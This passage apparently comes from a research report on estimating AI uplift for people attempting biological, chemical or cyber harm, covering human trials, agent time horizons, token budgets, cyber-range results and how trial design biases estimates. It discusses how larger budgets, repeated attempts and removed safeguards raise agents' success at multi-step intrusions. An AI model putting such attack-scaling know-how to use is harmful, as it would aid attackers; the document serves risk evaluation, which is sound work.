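| Hack The Box | No | No | Yes | Yes | A difference between teams that chose AI and teams that didn't |
| Anthropic, crop protection exercise | No | No | No | Yes | A difference between two kinds of team with AI |
| *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* | No | Yes, on a different task | No | Yes | The effect of a way of working with AI |
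| Nixon and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | The effect of an AI teammate's role |

Comparing separate trials can't easily isolate the effect of teamwork on uplift. Active Site measured uplift for individuals in a laboratory and RAND measured it for teams writing plans, but the difference between their results would also reflect different tasks, models and safeguards. The same problem arises within one Anthropic system card. The company's chemical weapons trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, all working alone, while its biological exercises used teams but had no comparison group without AI.

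The one direct estimate therefore comes from pairs of office workers writing product proposals with GPT-4, and it may not carry over to a group trying to do harm. A language model can write a proposal almost entirely by itself, so it can easily replace a colleague on that task. In a laboratory, a colleague also contributes hands-on work and more hours, which a chatbot can't replace. A team could also check the AI's output for mistakes or have one member specialize in using it, as Anthropic's teams did.

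On the other hand, a group that already includes a trained biologist needs AI's knowledge of biology less, which would make the interaction between teamwork and AI smaller or negative. Researchers could test this by adding solo participants to a team trial, although testing for an interaction takes many more teams than measuring uplift alone. Until they do, an upper bound on uplift for teams has to allow for AI helping teams more than it helps individuals.

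## How AI agents perform on long tasks and with larger budgets

A group can put more effort into a task by adding members, working for longer or, if it uses AI agents, buying more computing. How much work an agent does depends mainly on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the group pays for it to read and write. The group can spend a larger token budget on one longer attempt or on many separate attempts.

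Long attempts by AI agents are cheap compared with human time. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a set of hacking exercises. Attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Active Site's participants each had 156 hours of laboratory sessions. At $28 an hour, the lower rate Zhang and colleagues paid, that time would cost about $4,400, enough for roughly 440 agent attempts at the average cost. However, an agent can't do the physical work that held back most of Active Site's novices, so the results below apply only to work on a computer.

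### RAND's trial and retest

RAND gave the same hacking challenges first to people and then to an AI agent. In the human trial, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people, from novices to technical users, up to eight hours to work on the challenges, half with AI chatbots and half without. The challenges formed three chains, each representing an attack from start to finish.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those results show a floor effect.

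AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping at every stage. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI encountered at least one, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up questions.

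In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| How the AI worked | As a chatbot | As an agent |
| Who carried out the steps | Participants | The agent, with minimal oversight |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
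| Result | Almost no completions of the harder chains | Every challenge solved, for under $20 in all |

The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a program stopped responding. They say these results reflect what AI could do in April 2026, a month before RAND published the trial. The trial's result was therefore not an upper bound even when it was published.

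Three things changed between the studies. First, the models were newer, which probably mattered a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same tools and budgets, and the newer ones solved more tasks on every test they compared. Second, the AI worked as an agent, so it could run a command, see the error and try again without waiting for somebody to type in its advice and report back. Third, people did much less of the work, which may also have helped, since Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored below the models they were using.

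RAND's results can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would require running the 2025 models as agents and giving participants the 2026 models as chatbots. Adding a group of novices who direct the agent themselves would show whether human involvement improves or worsens performance.

The retest also had no participants, so it doesn't show how many novices would manage to install and run the agent. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system, so starting afresh might have cost somewhat more. Nobody was defending the target systems in either study.

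### How METR measures the length of tasks

The agent solved all of RAND's challenges, so they can't measure how much longer a task it could handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates this limit with a time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to do tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, although METR has to estimate some lengths. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks.

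METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. In a hypothetical example where h is eight hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours, and the agent succeeds on 20% of tasks that take a person 32 hours. A company that wants dependable work would care most about the two-hour figure, while an attacker who can tolerate failing four times out of five might care more about the 32-hour one.

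METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Few of the tasks used to measure time horizons are still hard for the strongest agents. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once an agent passes nearly all of them, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and small changes in a few results can shift that estimate a lot. Much stronger models have come out since May, and this set of tasks can give only a lower bound on their time horizons.

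A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the software would often be quicker. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

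The horizon also doesn't translate directly into the length of a project. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent with a one-day horizon might therefore be able to complete months of work if that work splits into short, separate pieces. But METR (2026) also notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. Even a horizon of several months would therefore not clearly show that an agent could replace a team for that long.

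### The crossover in RE-Bench

Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a 2024 test that compared agents with human experts on seven problems in AI research. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With more time, the order reversed. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the best agent at 32. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, with the best one counting, so that result reflects the benefit of trying again more than the benefit of working longer on one project.

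People overtook the agents because they gained more from extra time. Agents then tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. According to AISI, this changed around November 2025. Working with Irregular, an AI security company, it found that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than most cyber evaluations allowed, and use them well.

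The crossover has since moved to much longer tasks, at least where a computer can check the work. RAND's agent took under an hour to solve challenges that almost all participants failed to solve in eight hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes results from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. Unlike RE-Bench, these tests don't give people and agents equal time on the same problems, so they don't show where, or whether, people would now overtake agents.

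### How success changes with the token budget

A token budget affects an agent's measured success much as a deadline affects a person's. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, so a fixed budget is most likely to run out on the longest tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests usually allow with larger ones. The table shows the average gain across six models.

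| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
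| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests showed small gains from larger budgets because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%, so budgets do matter there. On HealthBench, scores hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, so more computing of this kind doesn't help everywhere.

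On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the largest budget of 50 million tokens, meaning that their success rates were rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens before any attempt succeeded. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models could do.

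Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The next five points would require another 50 million tokens. Each further gain is more expensive than the last, but at around $10 an attempt, much larger budgets could still be affordable.

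A larger token budget also lengthens time horizons. For the best models released up to April 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking exercises rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because, according to AISI, the longest of these exercises takes a person 12 hours. Over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

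### Results on AISI's cyber ranges

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attack requires many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps.

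A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The table gives the December 2026 results, with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

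| Model | Completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%, at 95% confidence. The result for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that didn't finish, so its true success rate could be lower than reported.

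If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have counted fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. The model would have looked unreliable, mainly because the runs were a day too short.

These models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders. AISI tested only models, so the results can't measure uplift, but they show what someone with unrestricted access to such a model could get for a few hundred dollars. Models available without restrictions may be a few months behind the best ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with downloadable weights scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

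Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on harder challenges, which use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of attempts at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, called Elite.

### Why repeated attempts need a way to check success

If an agent succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. Lorge and Solomon used the same formula for groups. The successful attempt is useful only if somebody can recognize it, because picking one of the 20 at random leaves the chance of success at 10%. In a hacking exercise, the agent either gets into the system or doesn't, so checking takes almost no effort. If nobody can test a plan, having 20 convincing versions may be no more useful than having one.

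McFadyen and colleagues compared how much a larger budget helped models when they were told whether each answer was correct and when they were told only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with correctness feedback and 8.3 without it.

Even the 8.3 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of a model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most tests, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and scores didn't fall. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some tests by choosing among the answers.

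Feedback also helps within a single attempt. An agent that can run its program sees errors and fixes them, but an agent writing a plan without testing it can base later steps on an early mistake.

A model that fails a task tends to fail it again, which limits the value of repeated attempts. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, one attempt at each task solves about half of all the tasks, and ten attempts solve about two-thirds. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 99.9%. Using several models may help more than repeating one, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

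Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed. One attempt with 100 million sometimes succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a budget into separate attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where an agent builds on its earlier work.

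Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200. This cost is high when budgets are too small for agents to finish the task, falls as budgets grow, and rises again when agents spend tokens on attempts that can no longer succeed. For an actor who can recognize success and isn't harmed by failure, the cost per success is a better guide than the success rate of a single attempt.

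### Open-ended work

Agents look weaker on work that has no automatic test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

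Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

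On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias makes a larger budget less useful, because a model that misjudges quality can't reliably choose the best of its own attempts.

Epoch's tasks are open-ended but not months long. Drafting a short article is a much smaller job than writing the programs in MirrorCode, on which agents made weeks' worth of progress. The lack of a clear test of success therefore seems to hold agents back more than length does. Months of open-ended work could make the problem worse, because a poor early choice of direction might waste all the work that follows. A person with good judgment could correct some of those choices, so how much an agent adds to a long project may depend partly on who directs it.

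## How much depends on the user's skill and effort

Someone using an AI model has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones. A trial measures what its participants got out of the model, which may be much less than it could have provided. A persistent group might get more out of it by practicing, trying other models and tools, or putting one member in charge of the AI. If so, a trial of casual users would understate what the group could gain, even with the same task and model.

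### Novices with AI and models alone

Zhang and colleagues gave models the same biology questions as their participants. On the written tests, the models received each question without examples or coaching. Participants had at least 90 minutes per question and could use several models and the internet.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
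| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| Work with human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

If novices using the models had matched the models' own scores, their accuracy would have been 1.4 times as high on LAB-Bench and 1.9 times as high on the molecular biology test. The ratio of their accuracy to the control arm's would have risen by the same factors. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored higher than experts without AI, who scored 0.325, but novices using the models did not.

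One reason may be that novices didn't know when to trust the AI. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A person who can't judge a biology answer may reject a correct one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to defer, so other differences between participants or questions could explain this.

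Participants may also have misjudged which kind of help was valuable. Only 12% said error detection was the most useful, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. Yet AI access raised the share of responses with a major correction by an estimated 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67) and had no significant effect on how often people explained things in their own words.

Copying from the model works well on a test question with a fixed answer because the model can answer it alone. It would work less well on a long project, where the user has to combine many answers and one copied mistake can cause errors in later work. The gap on these tests is therefore good evidence that novices left some of the models' knowledge unused, but weaker evidence of how much they would leave unused on a project.

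Novices with AI beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But the results cover only 18 questions, each attempted by one person, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants found questions posted in full online.

People with AI also outscored the average model on the 13-hour virology exercise. Two of the four models refused most or all of that exercise, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The models' average is therefore a poor measure of how much they knew.

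### Heavier use in the laboratory

Active Site gave all its participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to an arm. The training covered how to write prompts, share images and documents, and deal with false answers. Its exercises were generic and didn't use examples from the laboratory tasks.

People in the AI arm then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph can help a novice ask about a sample or instrument they don't have the words to describe. The true share may be lower, because the count excludes images sent to Claude, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all AI use.

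Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Even the heaviest use was far less than the 50 million tokens AISI allowed an agent for a single hacking attempt, though the two counts aren't fully comparable because agents reread a lot of text as they work.

Hong and colleagues found that neither the number of tokens people used per session nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at the upkeep task. They argue that this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings more success.

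The estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. An increase of one standard deviation in token use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 2.73. Starting from the AI arm's average success rate of 69%, that would bring the rate to 75%, with an interval of 61% to 86%. The researchers tested this only on the upkeep task because too few people succeeded at the harder ones.

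People also chose how much to use the AI, and those whose samples kept dying would have had more reason to ask for help. Heavy users could therefore have succeeded no more often than light users even if the AI's advice helped them. A token count also measures only how much people talked to the model, not how well they questioned it or whether they followed its advice. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that more effort means more uplift, though it doesn't support the claim either.

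General ability did predict success. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at upkeep (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). Having AI gave a similar advantage, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. The relationship between reasoning and success was about the same in both arms, so there was no sign that AI helped the most able people more, although a trial of this size could easily have missed a difference.

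The 127 Active Site novices who took the reasoning test at the end of the trial were an able group, scoring about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population. Novices who reported more experience with AI did no better in the AI arm, but that estimate is also imprecise (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31).

Hong and colleagues think that tests of models alone may exaggerate how useful AI is to untrained novices, and their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. They suggest more intensive and frequent training in future trials. They also expect novices to get more out of AI as people become familiar with it and its interfaces improve, so a result from 2025 may not hold for later users.

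### What better tools and prompts can add

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers do some of it before a trial, by choosing tools and instructions, and users do the rest. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways to improve a finished model:

- giving it tools, such as a web browser
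- writing better prompts
- scaffolding, which means software that organizes the model's work into steps
- generating several solutions and selecting one
- generating data for further training

To compare methods tested on different tasks, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. If a plain model trained with compute C scores s(C), and the improved model scores s*(C), the compute-equivalent gain is the k for which s(kC) = s*(C). Most of the methods they surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many groups other than the developer could afford it.

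A method that improves a model as much as five times the training compute would doesn't produce five times as many successes. If a model's score on a test rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, a method equivalent to five times the compute would add 7 points, and one equivalent to 20 times would add 13. The gains from several methods may also overlap, so multiplying them together could overstate their combined effect.

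These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, users often had to add tools to a model themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants had a ready-made research tool that searched the web and wrote reports. They used it on only 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI, partly because the researchers had told them to use it sparingly and limited them to one request an hour.

In its virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether better tools would make up for users' shortcomings. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed protocol for a difficult procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with extra tools and nobody directing it.

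| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Replacing the biologist with extra tools made little difference to the average number of critical failures, while replacing the older model with the newer one reduced it by more than two. The best biologist had two critical failures, one fewer than the best agent run. Anthropic's results suggest that these biologists got about as much out of the model as it could achieve alone, unlike many of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the samples are small, and different tools might have helped more.

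Further training on specialized data may help with errors that better prompting doesn't fix. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems trained specifically for biology make significantly fewer errors of the kind general-purpose models gave novices in the assembly task. They didn't test whether novices would finish the task more often with such a system.

Using more testers can also change the result, because some people get much more from a model than others. When three chemistry experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero out of four. With only one tester, Anthropic could have concluded either that the model was valuable or that it was useless.

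Small trial groups are also likely to miss rare successes. None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. If one in ten such biologists could write one, 28% of groups of 12 would include nobody who could. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%. A determined team that could try out many members with the AI might find someone able to do it.

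### Knowing which answers are wrong

Anthropic's other tests of Mythos Preview compared users with different kinds of expertise. Ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defense spent up to 16 hours each planning a catastrophic scenario with the model. Graders judged that no plan both benefited a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. But specialists in virology and weapons defense consistently produced largely feasible plans with the same model.

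Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. The comparison can't show how much it multiplied specialists' abilities, because no specialists worked without AI and Anthropic says experts could already devise workable plans. The comparison does show that an upper bound based only on biologists without the relevant expertise would have been too low for a group that included a specialist.

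The specialists found the model most helpful in subjects they knew least about. One of them pointed out that this may be partly because people are bad at recognizing errors outside their own field. Users' ratings could therefore exaggerate uplift more when the users are less able to check the model's advice.

In tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Some of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to produce plans. They found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers, and reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible.

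A partner skilled with AI may make up for some missing knowledge. Anthropic repeated its crop protection exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, again pairing each biologist with an AI expert. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, whereas generalists took the top two places in the earlier exercise. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

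Still, the specialists noticed a trade-off between parts of the design that was missing from the model's output. All the biologists had PhDs, so the exercise is evidence that AI can help a trained biologist work in a neighboring field, but much weaker evidence that an AI expert could make up for having no biologist.

### The budget dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model couldn't stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. An outside review agreed that this was probably right, but argued that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on one test by giving it too few resources.

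In the test, people or models study a small set of measurements, predict how well other biological sequences would perform, and design better ones. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people recruited from among the leading US specialists in machine learning and biology. The participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours for running tools, one million tokens and a graphics processor.

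The review estimated that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. It priced a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. These prices imply a higher range than the review gave, unless it also counted other costs, such as the graphics processor.

Even $50 may be too high an estimate for the model's side. AISI's hacking attempts had budgets 50 times as large and all cost less than $60, although prices differ between models. But comparing costs makes the test look more unequal than comparing time does. People had at most one and a half times as long as the model, and a specialist's hour is more expensive largely because the specialist's skills are scarce.

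Anthropic also tried a larger budget, which the review doesn't mention. In a second version of the test, models had 24 hours for running tools, two million tokens and eight graded reports on earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but because the larger budget and the reports were introduced together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the budget.

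With the smaller budget, Mythos 5.1 already beat 90% of the human participants at prediction and 75% at design. These scores are best read as lower bounds on its ability. The review recommended that Anthropic publish results at several budgets, which would show whether the model was still improving when its resources ran out.

A higher score on this test probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's conclusion. The company based it mainly on the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only experts could catch. Better prompts and tools reduced some of these problems, but Anthropic says that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". It also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult even for expert researchers with a lot of AI experience.

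The review's other main concern was that this judgment came from a small number of people. According to the review, some of the tests may have had fewer than ten experts, including the three chemists who disagreed so sharply. Another objection was that no independent group had assessed the evidence on chemical and biological risks. A larger budget for the model would not fix either problem.

### Pay and motivation

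Most of the people who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests were staff paid by the hour regardless of their score. The researchers cite this as a reason to believe few people cheated, since nobody had much to gain from a better score. For the same reason, people had little financial incentive to keep working on a hard question instead of stopping early.

Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". In a trial, "protocol" usually means the study plan, so the bonus was probably for staying to the end rather than for succeeding at the tasks. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, which suggests that the pay kept most of them coming back, but attendance doesn't show how hard they tried.

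Critics of such trials argue that paid volunteers are a poor substitute for determined attackers. An attacker might look for better tools and keep trying after failures that would make a volunteer give up. A large bonus for success could bring volunteers' motivation closer to an attacker's.

A bonus would probably raise success rates in both arms, so its effect on uplift is hard to predict. The gap would shrink if people without AI used the extra effort to find for themselves what others get from a model, and grow if people with AI learned to use it better. None of the trials described here varied pay at random, so they can't show which effect is larger. In either case, a trial of people with little reason to try hard would probably underestimate what a motivated group could achieve with AI.

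The usual reply is that motivation doesn't make people skilled. None of the PhD biologists in Anthropic's trial wrote a complete protocol in the 16 hours they had. A determined novice who can't recognize bad advice may keep following it. So there is good reason to doubt that a bonus alone would have produced many more successes in an eight-week laboratory trial.

This argument is weaker for a group with months to work, because motivated people can learn skills or recruit someone who has them. Learning to use AI well should also take much less time than learning biology. Four hours of training and eight weeks of part-time practice may be too little to match the AI experts on Anthropic's teams, but a group with a year could probably do it.

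Persistence can also replace more expertise when mistakes are easy to see, as in the hacking challenges that RAND's agent solved with almost no expert guidance. But a flaw in a written plan can be hard to see, and a group without an expert could work on the plan for months without finding it.

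## Where trials are easier than real attempts

Short deadlines, solo work and casual use of AI mostly make trials understate what a determined group could achieve, but other features of the same trials make the work easier than a real attempt. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift if the task is too simple, or if researchers provide facilities that an attacker starting from scratch would struggle to get.

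If a feature multiplies success rates by the same factor in both arms, the risk ratio stays the same but the difference grows.

### Supplied workspaces and materials

Active Site gave both arms free use of a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they didn't have to buy anything or avoid attention. In the assembly task, they could send products for testing every day and get results within 24 hours. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a working laboratory.

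These advantages raised success rates in both arms. On the production task, 18% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 12% of people without it. Suppose only one in ten people in each arm could have obtained the laboratory and supplies themselves. The rates would fall to 1.8% and 1.2%, so the ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would shrink from 6 points to 0.6. If AI doubled the share of people who could get a laboratory, the rates would be 3.6% and 1.2%, and the ratio would rise to 3. Supplying a workspace therefore exaggerates the difference if AI doesn't help people get one, and leaves out part of the uplift if AI does help.

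Ho and Berg cite virology experts who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They also give the counterargument that many people already have access to one. For a group that includes someone with access, Active Site's laboratory made the trial no easier than a real attempt. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had no training on the equipment and couldn't ask anyone for help.

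### Tasks split into separate parts

Active Site also divided the work into tasks that didn't depend on each other's products, and nobody had to take a project from beginning to end. The researchers supplied what people needed for production, so a mistake in assembly couldn't spoil production, and they made assembly simpler than it usually is.

Testing each stage of a project separately raises success rates, but it can make uplift look smaller. Suppose a project has five stages, and people complete each one 80% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with it. In a trial of one stage, the success rate with AI would be 1.1 times the rate without it. Over all five stages, the success rates would be 33% without AI and 59% with it, a ratio of 1.8.

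That calculation assumes that AI helps equally at every stage, but in RAND's cyber trial it helped novices most at the start of each chain. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports large uplift in finding information and substantial uplift in design, but low and uncertain uplift over the whole process, where newer models didn't always help more than older ones. The evidence on the whole process comes mainly from Anthropic's trials, which outsiders can't repeat.

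### Safeguards switched off

Active Site turned off the models' safety filters, and Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trials. These changes affect only the people with AI, so they can increase both the ratio and the difference compared with a trial of the public version of the same model.

Amazon's repeat test comes closest to a direct comparison. After the company added protections, gains fell below its thresholds. Refusals also slowed participants in RAND's cyber trial. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which left the safeguards on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. Because they were novices, they may not have noticed when a model's answers left something out.

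Switching safeguards off is still the right choice for estimating an upper bound on uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as improved but imperfect, and a determined group could look for a model without any. The results overstate uplift only for people who would give up when safeguards blocked them.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Nobody carried out the plans in the trials by RAND, Anthropic and Amazon. Gupta and colleagues call this the most fundamental limitation of Amazon's study and describe the graders' estimates as "projective", meaning predictions rather than measurements. In the chemical part of that study, graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, but the more pessimistic panel of experts put the average chance of a plan leading to a successful release at only 11%.

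Grading written plans can overstate or understate uplift. Suppose 20% of people without AI and 40% of people with it write a plan that graders consider workable, and one in ten of those plans would succeed in practice. The true success rates would be 2% and 4%. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be 2 percentage points instead of 20. If plans written with AI had more hidden mistakes and only one in 20 succeeded, the uplift would disappear. If AI also helped people carry out their plans, so that one in five of the AI group's plans succeeded, the ratio would be 4.

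The large gains on written tasks and small gains in Active Site's laboratory trial suggest that written tests usually overstate uplift. But no trial has compared people's plans with what those same people could then do.

In Amazon's trial, the researchers chose the weapon and the target, which spared participants two decisions that a real group could get wrong, and graders made an allowance for time pressure. But three of the four scenarios described a lone attacker with $7,500, so graders may have given low scores to plans that a group with more money could carry out.

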